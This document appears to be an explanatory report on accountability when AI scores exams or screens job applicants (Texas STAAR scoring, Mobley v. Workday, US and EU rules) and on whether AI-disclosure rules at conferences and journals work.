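Texas lets school districts request that a person rescore an answer. Parents have to go through the district, which pays a fee unless the score changes. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram, citing a local television station, reports that the Arlington district spent over $200,000 on more than 4,000 rescores, or about $50 each.

Rescoring requests for Texas reading exams rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a Texas Tribune story. The state raised more than 13,300 scores after the 2026 reviews, or about one for every five requests.

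The software had given 58% of the scores that went up, and people had given 42%. If people scored about 28% of answers, as they did in 2024, their scores made up a disproportionate share of those raised. This does not prove that the software is more accurate, because people receive the borderline answers, on which scorers are more likely to disagree, and districts choose which answers to send back.

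The state also points out that scores changed on fewer than 0.5% of all written answers on the reading exams. Nobody rescored the great majority of those answers, so this figure is not an error rate. The one-in-five figure is no better an estimate for all students, since districts presumably submit the scores they find most suspicious. A fairer test would have people rescore a random sample without knowing who or what gave the first score, and count changes in both directions.

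Districts also have their own reason to appeal, because exam results affect the A–F ratings that Texas gives to schools. A district may prefer to pay for rescores that could improve a rating. It has less reason to pay when a student's higher score would make no difference to the school, even if the first score was wrong.

Some scoring errors do not come from the engine. The Texas Tribune reported in September 2026 that an annual review had changed scores in 11 districts and raised the ratings of nine schools and five districts. The engine had scored none of the answers involved.

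A successful rescore gives the student a better score, but the agency's description of the process promises only the new result, not an explanation of the original score. After the engine's first use in December 2023, the state did not release students' essays. Texas Education Agency's *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* offered districts extra information only about essays that scored zero, such as how many were blank, and the chance to request an appointment. The appeal process therefore corrects individual scores better than it holds anyone accountable for them.

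### When the marker brings the chatbot

Suppose a lecturer has 80 essays to mark. The lecturer pastes each one into a chatbot with the marking criteria, reads the suggested marks and comments, changes a few, and returns the rest as their own. The university doesn't know about this.

The lecturer still answers for the marks, as Neals did for the intern's research. A student can ask why an essay received 58, and the lecturer ought to be able to explain. If the lecturer read the essay carefully and agrees with the chatbot, the judgement may well be theirs. If they only skimmed it, they could ask the chatbot for a justification and pass that on too. That explanation would sound convincing but would not show how the lecturer reached the mark.

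England has a clear rule that AI cannot be the only marker, because Ofqual, which regulates the organisations that award school and vocational qualifications there, defines an assessor as a person. This definition covers both marking work and reviewing someone else's marking. Gateway Qualifications, one of the awarding organisations, explains the rule in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* and applies it to all its qualifications, including work that schools and colleges mark themselves.

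The Texas system would break this rule, because no person sees most of the answers there. The definition also covers reviews of marking, so if a student in England challenges a mark, software alone should not decide the review. Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper on high-stakes exams, treats transparency and accountability as necessary for public confidence in qualifications.

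But the rule is harder to apply to the lecturer with 80 essays, who was involved in the marking and can say that the final judgement was theirs. A ban on AI as the *sole* marker leaves open how much of the judgement must come from the person, and nobody can tell from a mark and a paragraph of comments how much did. ICML's experience with reviewers suggests that some markers would break even a stricter rule, although teachers' workloads and reasons to comply differ from reviewers'.

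Official and private use also differ in what happens after somebody finds an error:

| | Texas engine | Massachusetts software, grades 3–8 | A marker's undisclosed chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the institution know that AI gave the score? | Yes | Yes | Only if the marker admits it or leaves evidence |
| Who can start a correction? | The district, for a fee | The school, within a short window | The student, by questioning the mark |
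| Who marks the work again? | A trained scorer | The contractor arranges it | Perhaps the same marker, or a colleague |
| Can one error lead to others? | Yes, through the scoring records | Yes, as it did in 2025 | Probably not |

The last row may be the most important. One teacher's complaint in Lowell led to corrections for students across Massachusetts, because the authorities knew that the same system had scored all the essays. If one of the invented lecturer's students complains successfully, the university will probably correct only that student's mark. It has no reason to look at the other 79, because it doesn't know that all 80 marks have a common cause.

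A second marker is less useful if they consult a chatbot similar to the first marker's, since both markers may then make the same mistakes. A student who appeals could reasonably ask both markers whether they used AI. But unless the markers have to answer and there is some record to check, the student has to take their word for it.

### When human marks are no longer human

Exam authorities use human marks to train and check the official AI scorer. If a human marker secretly copies a chatbot's marks, those marks enter the data as human judgements, and the authority loses part of the standard it uses to find errors. Private chatbot use doesn't have this effect in the court cases.

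This argument concerns a weakness in the design and does not rest on a documented case. Scorers may work under supervision or with software that makes copying difficult. But the damage could be large. In spring 2024, Texas had people score about 927,000 randomly chosen answers, and Cambium retrained the engine on some of the earliest. Nearly 7 million other answers received no human score. While a classroom teacher's chatbot affects that teacher's students, a scorer's chatbot can, through the retrained engine, affect students whose answers the scorer never saw.

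An invented example shows how contamination hides errors. Suppose that an engine gives too low a score to 100 of the 1,000 essays in a random check, perhaps because they have an unusual structure. Independent human scorers would give 90 of the 100 the right score, so the check would reveal 90 errors. Now suppose that scorers secretly copy a chatbot on 30% of the essays, and the chatbot has the same weakness as the engine. The number of errors the check reveals is

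100 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 63.

The engine appears to have improved but is as bad as before. If Cambium's successor then trained a new engine on these essays, the training data would contain 37 wrong scores for unusual essays instead of 10. The new engine would learn the fault more thoroughly, and the next check would be less likely to find it.

The safeguards in Texas depend on the same human marks. The confidence value estimates whether the engine's score will match a person's, so contaminated marks would also affect which answers the engine sends to people. Two people score every essay sent to human scorers, and an expert steps in if their scores differ by more than a point. If both scorers consulted the same chatbot, they would tend to agree, and the expert would be less likely to see the essay.

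If human scorers used a chatbot, the engine could look worse as well as better. Where the chatbot scored differently from the engine, agreement would fall, and the authority might blame the engine for a problem among its human scorers. The standard for exact agreement also depends on how often two people agree, so scorers who used the same chatbot would raise the standard the engine has to meet. Retraining the engine on their scores would then push it towards the chatbot's scoring patterns.

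A good model may mark more accurately than a tired person, in which case copying its marks could improve the training data. But the authority could find this out only by comparing the chatbot with people who had marked independently, so it needs to know which marks came from the chatbot. An openly labelled second model could be a useful check. It would probably have flagged the zero in Lowell, for example, because a technical fault in one system is unlikely to appear in another. Secret use loses this benefit because nobody knows there are two models to compare.

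Exam authorities could protect themselves by keeping a small set of answers that people have marked under supervision, without access to AI. They could mix these answers into scorers' normal work and check whether each scorer's marks were closer to the supervised marks or to those of common chatbots. Texas already has sample answers with scores that teachers agreed on, but it chooses clear examples of each score, which a chatbot may well mark correctly. The supervised set would also need to include borderline and unusual answers. Supervisors in Texas also rescore a small share of human-scored answers, which can catch a wrong mark but can't show that it came from a chatbot.

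Texas will soon have a chance to build such a set. The Texas Education Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a new exam programme will replace STAAR from the 2027–28 school year. If the state scores the written answers automatically, it will need human marks to train and check the software, and the people producing those marks will have easy access to capable chatbots.

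## Who answers when hiring software and recruiters' own chatbots both screen applicants?

Texas publishes an account of how its software scores exams, so students can learn that AI may have marked their work. But job applicants often receive only a rejection email. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, cites surveys showing that more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring. If the employer approved the tool, its assessment of an applicant is an official AI judgement. A recruiter may also paste the applicant's CV into a personal chatbot without the employer or the applicant knowing.

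### One CV, two AI judgements

Suppose a 52-year-old accountant applies to a company that manages its hiring with Workday, a widely used human resources platform. The company has switched on a feature called Candidate Skills Match. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) explains that the feature extracts skills from the job posting and the application, then rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday says its customers can turn such features off or ignore them.

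In this invented example, hiring software rates an accountant "good". The recruiter has 200 applications to get through and asks a personal chatbot whether the accountant deserves an interview. The chatbot points to a two-year gap in the CV and advises against an interview. The recruiter agrees and rejects the application.

| Step | Record | Who controls it | What the accountant can discover |
|---|---|---|---|
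| Application arrives | The form, the CV and the time | The employer, on Workday's systems | Everything they submitted |
| Software rates the match | The rating "good" | The employer, on Workday's systems | Usually nothing, unless a law requires notice or a court orders disclosure |
| Recruiter consults a chatbot | Perhaps a chat history | The recruiter and the chatbot company | Nothing, unless the recruiter tells somebody |
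| Recruiter rejects the application | The decision, perhaps with a reason | The employer | The rejection |

An investigator with access to the company's files would find that the software rated the accountant favourably and a person did not. The recruiter could explain the decision by citing the accountant's two-year gap in employment, without mentioning the chatbot. If the accountant had spent those two years being treated for cancer, the chatbot's advice may have led the company to penalise an illness, while the official software appears not to be at fault.

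The chatbot's judgements could also influence the official software. Plaintiffs suing Workday allege that one of its tools learns which applicants an employer disfavours and recommends similar people less often. Workday says this tool only connects employers to other companies' AI features. But if any screening software learns this way, a recruiter who copies a chatbot's rejections is training that software on the chatbot's judgements.

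### How many recruiters do this?

The evidence on unapproved AI use by recruiters is thin. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites a survey by the careers company MyPerfectResume in which 73% of employers said they use AI in hiring decisions. Half said their tools automatically reject "up to 50%" of applications before a person sees them, which could mean anything from almost none to half. The survey does not separate software the employer approved from chatbots that recruiters chose for themselves.

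The best broad evidence comes from a large study, cited by Kim and colleagues, in which about half of employees admitted breaking their organisation's AI policy. Recruiters have a similar temptation, because they must read many documents quickly and a chatbot can summarise each one in seconds, so some probably do the same. But the figure covers every kind of work, so it cannot show what share of applicants have had their CVs assessed by an unapproved model.

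An anonymous survey could find out fairly cheaply how recruiters use their own chatbots to screen applicants. It would need questions on whether they had pasted a real applicant's CV into a chatbot, whose account they used, what they asked for and whether their employer allowed it. ICML's survey of reviewers could serve as a model.

### The case against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American lawsuit about official AI screening. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, filed it in 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) summarizes his allegations that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer had rejected him. According to the allegations, one application sent at 12:55 a.m. was rejected at 1:50 a.m.,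 which suggests that no person had read it. He was also allegedly rejected for a job with almost the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing for that company.

The surviving federal claims allege *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. A plaintiff has to identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because nothing in the complaint suggested that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate, but she allowed Mobley to ask to restore them if evidence of intent emerged.

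Mobley now has three fellow plaintiffs, and their claims cover race, sex, age and disability. HR Dive reports that one of them alleges discrimination based on having asthma and having survived cancer. According to the complaint, screening tools can treat medical leave, or patterns that resemble treatment and recovery, as signs of poor health.

Workday denies all this. It told Reuters that its technology looks only at job qualifications and that its tools do not make hiring decisions.

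### When a supplier is the employer's agent

Workday's customers, not Workday itself, turned Mobley down for jobs. But the federal laws against discrimination at work define an "employer" to include "any agent" of the employer. Lin held that a supplier can be such an agent if an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting candidates or choosing whom to interview. This applies whether the supplier uses staff or software.

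Most software companies fall outside this definition. Lin gives the example of an employer who sorts workers by birthdate in a spreadsheet and filters out everyone over 40. The spreadsheet company is not the employer's agent, because its product takes no part in deciding whom to hire. A company whose email program delivers the rejections isn't an agent either. Workday is different because its tools allegedly recommend some applicants and reject others.

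At the hearing, Lin asked about a supplier who secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer who didn't know what the tool did could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the supplier could not be liable either, nobody would be. This is a legal version of Thompson's problem of many hands. The agent theory addresses it by making the party that knows how the tool works answerable alongside the party that uses it.

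Lin repeated in the order that employers still cannot avoid liability by delegating hiring, so an applicant may be able to sue both the employer and the software vendor.

In June 2026, Lin went further under California law, ruling that a supplier acting for an employer is liable for its own conduct even if the applicant hasn't first shown that the employer is liable, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. People who live and apply for jobs outside California can also use the state's law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there.

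### Where the case stands

| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | The disparate impact claims can proceed on the theory that Workday is an agent. Workday is not an "employment agency", because it does not find candidates for employers. |
| May 2025 | Applicants aged 40 and over can join the age claim together. |
| March 2026 | The federal age discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees. |
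| May 2026 | Workday need not hand over its bias tests or its customers' applicant data. |
| June 2026 | The California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim can proceed. |
| July 2026 | Workday cannot appeal immediately on whether the age law covers applicants. |

HR Dive covers the March ruling, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* covers the July 2026 one. These rulings establish that the plaintiffs' theory is legally possible and that their allegations are specific enough to investigate. None of them decides whether Workday's tools discriminate.

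The case could affect a very large number of people. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software, though AI may not have been responsible for every rejection.

Private lawsuits like this one also matter more now. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using the disparate impact theory to enforce civil rights law. Applicants can still bring disparate impact claims, but they must gather the evidence at their own expense.

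### What the plaintiffs managed to find out

Even joining the case was difficult, because applicants rarely know which employers used AI. Under a plan from August 2025, applicants would name employers on a form, and an outside administrator would check whether those employers had used Workday's AI features. The employers would then help determine whether the applicant had been denied a recommendation. The court approved a final plan in December, and the lawyers who brought the case gave people until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026).

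Workday gave the plaintiffs a list of its customers in October 2025. In its January *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California criticised their lawyers for not having subpoenaed any of those companies. Some of the evidence was therefore missing because nobody had asked for it.

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled against the plaintiffs on the two most useful kinds of evidence they sought from Workday. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes the ruling.

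Beeler first held that *attorney-client privilege*, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected Workday's bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to advise the company. Workday can therefore keep saying publicly that it tests its products rigorously while the people suing it cannot see the results. A reasonable argument for this is that companies might stop testing if they had to give their tests to opponents. But a test that only the company's lawyers can read does not provide accountability in Bovens's sense, because no forum can question it.

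Beeler also found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) explains that the finding depended largely on Workday's contract, which gives customers ownership of the data. The plaintiffs can subpoena the employers instead, but some of the companies they approached told them to ask Workday. Workday and the employers could therefore each refer the plaintiffs to the other, although both knew where the data was.

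Workday did have to hand over the workforce reports it files with the federal government, because it uses the same AI tools for its own hiring. The reports may help show whether Workday knew about race or sex disparities, but they are poor evidence for the age claim because the standard federal workforce report does not break employees down by age.

### Why the suit does not reach the recruiter's chatbot

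If the accountant joined the lawsuit and won, the judgment would concern Workday's tools, which had rated the accountant "good", and not the chatbot that prompted the rejection.

The agent theory depends on delegation by the employer. The employer in the example gave Workday a role in screening but gave the chatbot company none. An applicant could argue that the theory should still cover the chatbot company because its chatbot, unlike Lin's spreadsheet, took part in the decision. The company would reply that it sold a general-purpose tool to an individual and never agreed to screen anybody for this employer. That reply is strong, and Lin's rulings do not address this situation.

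The recruiter is also difficult to sue. In *Miller v. Maxwell's International*, the federal appeals court that covers California held that supervisors are not personally liable under the main federal laws on race, sex and age discrimination. It reasoned that an employer that has to pay damages will quickly correct the employee responsible, but an employer can do that only if it finds out what the employee did.

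The employer answers for its recruiters' decisions whatever tools they used, so in principle it is liable for discrimination by both the software and the chatbot. In practice, disparate impact is much easier to prove against software that treats thousands of people in the same way. If a recruiter using a chatbot interviews six of 30 applicants over 40 and nine of 30 younger ones, the rates are 20% and 30%, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance. If official software produced the same rates for 3,000 applicants in each group, chance would be an implausible explanation.

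Lin let applicants over 40 join together because all their claims depend on whether one system has a disparate impact. Applicants screened by fifty recruiters who use different chatbots and ask different questions would have no such common issue. The employer could reduce its risk by banning personal chatbots, but an unenforced ban may do little except make recruiters less willing to admit what they used.

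If a plaintiff did learn about the chat, it might be easier to obtain than Workday's tests. Favro's *AI Governance* describes how a court refused privilege for 31 documents that a criminal defendant had generated with the chatbot Claude. Another court refused it for a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs. A recruiter who asked a chatbot about a CV was not seeking legal advice, so privilege would probably not protect the conversation. The plaintiff would still have to get it before the recruiter deleted it. The employer might also say that it has no control over an employee's personal account, as Workday said about its customers' data.

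### American rules on automated hiring

No general federal law governs AI in hiring, so an applicant's rights depend partly on where the job is. Three sets of state and city rules cover records, audits and notice.

| Place | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California | In force since 1 October 2025 | Existing discrimination law applies to automated systems, and employers must keep the data for four years |
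| New York City | Enforced since July 2023 | A yearly bias audit, a public summary and notice to candidates |
| Colorado | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Notice, records and human review |

Regulations adopted by California's Civil Rights Council define an automated-decision system as a computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. Employers must keep such a system's input data and results. Ordinary spreadsheets and word processors are exempt as long as they do not make the decision.

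A chatbot that advises a recruiter not to interview someone appears to fit this definition. The employer would then have to keep the CV the recruiter pasted in and the chatbot's answer for four years, even though both are in an account the employer cannot see. This gives employers a reason to provide an approved tool that saves conversations. CDF Labor Law warns that if an employer fails to keep data on the effects of its hiring, a plaintiff or agency may be able to infer that those effects were discriminatory.

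**New York City.** Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor test an automated hiring tool within the year before they use it. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each group:

impact ratio = (share of the group that the tool selects) / (share of the most-selected group that it selects).

If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law requires the employer to publish the ratios but sets no minimum. It covers only race, ethnicity and sex, so an audit under it would not reveal the age or disability discrimination that Mobley alleges. Sellers also cites Stanford research showing that a tool can pass a bias audit overall and still systematically screen out some applicants.

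New York City's law on automated hiring tools has had little visible effect. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule people. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test, and an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

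The city's enforcement was also weak. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller looked at 32 companies that the city had already reviewed. The city had found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department in charge.

A recruiter who follows a chatbot's recommendation without much thought may be using an automated tool covered by this law, without the audit and notice it requires. But the city missed likely violations by companies whose websites it could inspect, so it has little chance of detecting a recruiter's use of a chatbot.

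In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI, but replaced it before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and covers only automated technology used in "consequential decisions". According to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, the new law focuses on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

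Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law that replaced the state's AI Act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. An applicant whose employer gives no notice therefore cannot sue under this law and must rely on the attorney general to act. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* adds that the law covers technology that materially influences a decision, and that the attorney general must adopt disclosure rules by the day the law takes effect.

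Human review is a good safeguard when the official software makes a mistake. It is less useful to the accountant, because the official software rated the accountant well and a human made the rejection. Even if a company offered a second human review in good faith, the second reviewer could consult the same chatbot as the first.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 is much broader than any of the American rules. It divides responsibility between two main roles. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. If a European company screens applicants with a supplier's software, the supplier is normally the provider and the company is the deployer.

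The strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which the Act identifies mainly by what they are for. Several of the listed uses appear in the earlier cases:

- In hiring, the list includes systems intended to filter applications or evaluate candidates.
- In education, it includes systems that decide admissions or evaluate what students have learned. An engine like the one in Texas would qualify.
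- In courts, it includes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law. A tool that only formats documents would not count.

Peer review is not on the list, so a conference could attach an AI review to every paper without taking on these duties. The Act also exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. Software that scores applicants' suitability for a job usually profiles them.

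A high-risk system must record events automatically while it runs. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. That minimum is much shorter than California's four years, and a rejected applicant may take longer than six months to suspect something went wrong.

Deployers of a high-risk system must tell people when it makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 also gives a person a right to an explanation if the decision rests on the system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A specific person can therefore demand an explanation from a specific organisation, which is close to what accountability requires and considerably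 more than Mobley received.

### Does a pasted CV turn the user into a provider?

These rights depend on the system being high-risk, and a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't. Under the Act, that classification depends on the system's *intended purpose*, which the provider sets out in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that advertises its chatbot for screening CVs is the provider of a high-risk system, but if it sells the chatbot as a general assistant, the accountant may have no right under Article 86 to hear about its use.

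Article 25 could close this gap. Under it, a user who makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes the provider, even if the system is general-purpose. Evaluating job candidates is a high-risk purpose. On a literal reading, a recruiter who asks a chatbot whether to interview someone has given it that purpose and becomes a provider.

There is a good reason to read the rule as covering the pasted CV. Otherwise, people could avoid the Act by doing high-risk work with a tool that nobody had labelled for it, and the applicant would lose the protection because the recruiter chose the less suitable product.

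But a recruiter who counted as the chatbot's provider would have to manage risks, write technical documentation, assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and register it in an EU database. One recruiter cannot do this for a chatbot built by somebody else, and the original provider would not have to share its documentation if it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. The Act has a separate term, *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, for using a system in a way its provider did not intend. That term better describes pasting in a single CV, since one question doesn't change what the chatbot is for.

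The more convincing reading is that Article 25 covers a settled practice but probably not an isolated question to a chatbot. A recruitment team that writes a standard prompt and runs every application through the same chatbot has in effect built a screening system and given the chatbot a new purpose. Article 25 does not define when one-off use becomes a practice. A recruiter who pastes in 200 CVs over a month, asking the same question each time, falls somewhere between the two.

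It is also unclear whether the new provider would be the recruiter or the employer. If a manager encouraged the practice, the employer has little excuse. An employer that had banned it could argue that the recruiter acted without its authority, but a regulator might well be unsympathetic if the employer had benefited from the faster screening and never checked how its recruiters achieved it.

### When the EU rules apply

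The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Under the original text, the duties on high-risk systems in hiring, education and courts were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Employers should check which date the amended Act contains.

Applicants in the EU already have some rights under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It lets people request a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, and it restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have significant effects. In 2023, the EU's highest court held in the SCHUFA case that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a ranking that a recruiter nearly always follows.

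The accountant could therefore ask the company for the "good" rating now, but the company would have to ask the recruiter before it could answer a question about the chatbot.

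## Do disclosure rules bring hidden AI use into the open?

An employer that asks its recruiters about their private use of chatbots depends on them to answer honestly. Disclosure rules are meant to require that honesty. So far, people have disclosed many harmless uses of AI under these rules, but there is little sign that the rules reveal the uses people most want to hide.

### Four kinds of rule

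A *ban*, such as the one ICML enforced for some reviewers in 2026, leaves nothing to disclose, at least in theory.

*Compulsory disclosure* covers every use. ICLR adopted this rule for its 2026 conference and applied it to authors, reviewers and area chairs.

*Role-based disclosure* covers only certain uses. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, which applies to its 2027 conference, requires authors to disclose LLM use for 12 kinds of task, such as proposing hypotheses, assisting with proofs and interpreting results. It only recommends disclosure for other tasks, such as making a paper more readable.

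The fourth option is to have *no rule*. ICML's area chairs were in this position.

| Rule | Who must disclose, and to whom | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban (ICML 2026) | Nobody, but reviewers affirm to the organisers that they complied | With the review | Deleted reviews and, for some, rejection of their own papers |
| Compulsory disclosure (ICLR 2026) | Authors, to readers and organisers; reviewers and area chairs, for their reviews | With the paper or review | Up to desk rejection |
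| Certain roles only (ICLR 2027 authors) | Authors, to readers and organisers | With the paper | Possible desk rejection for a model's falsehoods, but the policy names no penalty for omitting a task |
| No rule (ICML 2026 area chairs) | Nobody | Never | None |

### How ICLR enforced compulsory disclosure

ICLR's organisers treated a failure to disclose AI use as a breach of the conference's code of ethics. In November 2025, after complaints about AI-generated papers and reviews, ICLR announced that it would desk-reject papers with extensive, undisclosed AI use. But the organisers would act only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or an invented reference.

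ICLR (2026) later described how the organisers ran two AI-text detectors on all 76,139 of the conference's reviews and told area chairs which ones both detectors had classified as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs could take this into account when they reported low-quality reviews. The organisers did not want to punish reviewers who had used a model for help with writing but whose judgements were reasonable.

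This was a sensible way to treat imperfect detectors, but it made the disclosure rule mostly a rule about quality. A reviewer who secretly used a model and submitted a plausible review was unlikely to be punished. The organisers' account doesn't include the number of reviewers who disclosed AI use, or any case of a reviewer being punished only for failing to disclose it.

### What Pangram's estimate can show

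Pangram, a company that sells an AI-text detector, estimated that 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the detector put 15,899 reviews in this category and found at least light AI editing in more than half of all reviews.

Pangram also ran the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It classified none of them as fully AI-generated and about one in 1,000 as lightly edited, which is good evidence that it rarely mistakes untouched human writing for a model's. But the test can't show in how many of the 15,899 reviews a person formed the judgement and a model turned their notes into prose, because the 2022 reviews could not include any like this. Pangram has a commercial interest in the question, and the article ends by urging conferences to adopt AI detection.

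Even a perfect detector could not measure concealment. Pangram's estimate would be 21% whether all 15,899 reviewers had disclosed that a model wrote their review or none had, so it does not show whether the disclosure rule worked. Somebody would have to compare the detector's results with what each reviewer disclosed. That comparison would still miss reviewers who asked a model for a paper's weaknesses and then described them in their own words.

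Emi argues that many reviewers delegated their judgement as well as their writing, because reviews with more AI involvement had higher scores on average. But reviewers who use models may be more lenient than those who don't, or know less about the subject, and either could explain the higher scores even if they chose every score themselves.

### What authors disclosed

Authors' statements about AI use are easier to study because they are public. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found such statements in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. At EMNLP 2025, where authors could disclose AI use in a checklist instead, 40% of accepted papers had one.

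Those are high rates for rules with little enforcement, but the statements mostly concerned minor uses. At ICLR, 96.5% of them mentioned editing, 16.1% mentioned code and 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data. Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer science researchers to rate how necessary disclosure was for various tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Synthetic data scored highest, at 4.02, while editing for readability scored below 2.5. Authors most often disclosed a use that the surveyed researchers saw little need to disclose. Editing is probably also the most common use, so these figures do not prove that authors hid the others.

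One statement appeared word for word in 95 submissions, and shared authorship did not account for the repetition. It said that a model had only polished the language and that the authors took full responsibility. Pangram's detector classified the statement as AI-generated. It may have been true of all 95 papers, but readers could not tell from it how AI had been used in any particular one.

The statements for ICLR 2027, which has a compulsory section and a list of tasks, seem more informative. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 of them. In 98, authors reported more than help with the text, and in 24 of those, AI had done research work largely on its own. The new format may have prompted fuller answers, but authors may also have used AI for more of their research than a year earlier.

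### Journals with and without a policy

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) studied 5,114 leading journals and about 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, two allowed it without requiring disclosure, and 1,529 had no identifiable policy. The researchers used the wording of abstracts to estimate how much of the text was AI-generated. From 2023, this share rose at a similar rate in journals with and without a policy.

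That result is little evidence about disclosure, because nearly all the policies allowed AI use, so AI writing could have grown just as fast even if every author had disclosed it. A search of 75,172 full papers published since 2023 is more relevant. It found only 76 that disclosed AI help with writing. The disclosure rate was rising but had reached only 0.43% by early 2025, when about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it.

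The true disclosure rate was probably higher, because the search covered only the methods and acknowledgements sections. Many journals ask for a separate statement before the references, and a few ask for it in the cover letter or submission system. Even if the search missed three-quarters of the statements, there would still be about ten papers with signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it.

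About two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with a policy, and about 70% of the journals had one. If the policies had strongly encouraged disclosure, a larger share of the papers would probably have come from those journals. But 76 papers are too few to settle the question. He and Bu also did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some papers may predate it.

The contrast with ICLR's 64% suggests that how an institution asks may matter. ICLR asked every author on the submission form, whereas a journal's rule may be somewhere in its guidelines. The two groups also differ in field and date, so the form is only one possible explanation.

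### Concealment at work

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of employees who used AI at work had broken their employer's AI policy, and more than half had concealed their AI use. These figures include people who had done so only rarely. The survey covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, of whom 32,352 were employed.

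Some of this concealment may come from confusion about the rules, since 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed. People who are unsure may feel safer saying nothing than asking.

The survey also compared how many employees under different policies had uploaded sensitive company information or copyrighted material to public AI tools (see table).

| Employer's policy on generative AI | Share of AI users who had uploaded such material |
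|---|---|
| Ban | 67% |
| Policy guiding its use | 56% |
| Employee unsure | 38% |
| No policy | 33% |

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that bans may be ineffective, but these figures cannot show that a ban makes people behave worse. Employees who obey a ban on generative AI will often not count as AI users, so the 67% describes a group in which rule-breakers are overrepresented. Employers may also be more likely to impose a ban if they handle sensitive information or have already had a leak.

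### The cost of honesty

People also have a reason to hide their AI use, because others trust them less if they admit it. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, tested this in 13 experiments covering professors, job applicants, designers, investment funds and others. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, a university news article, reports that more than 5,000 people took part. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less if their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

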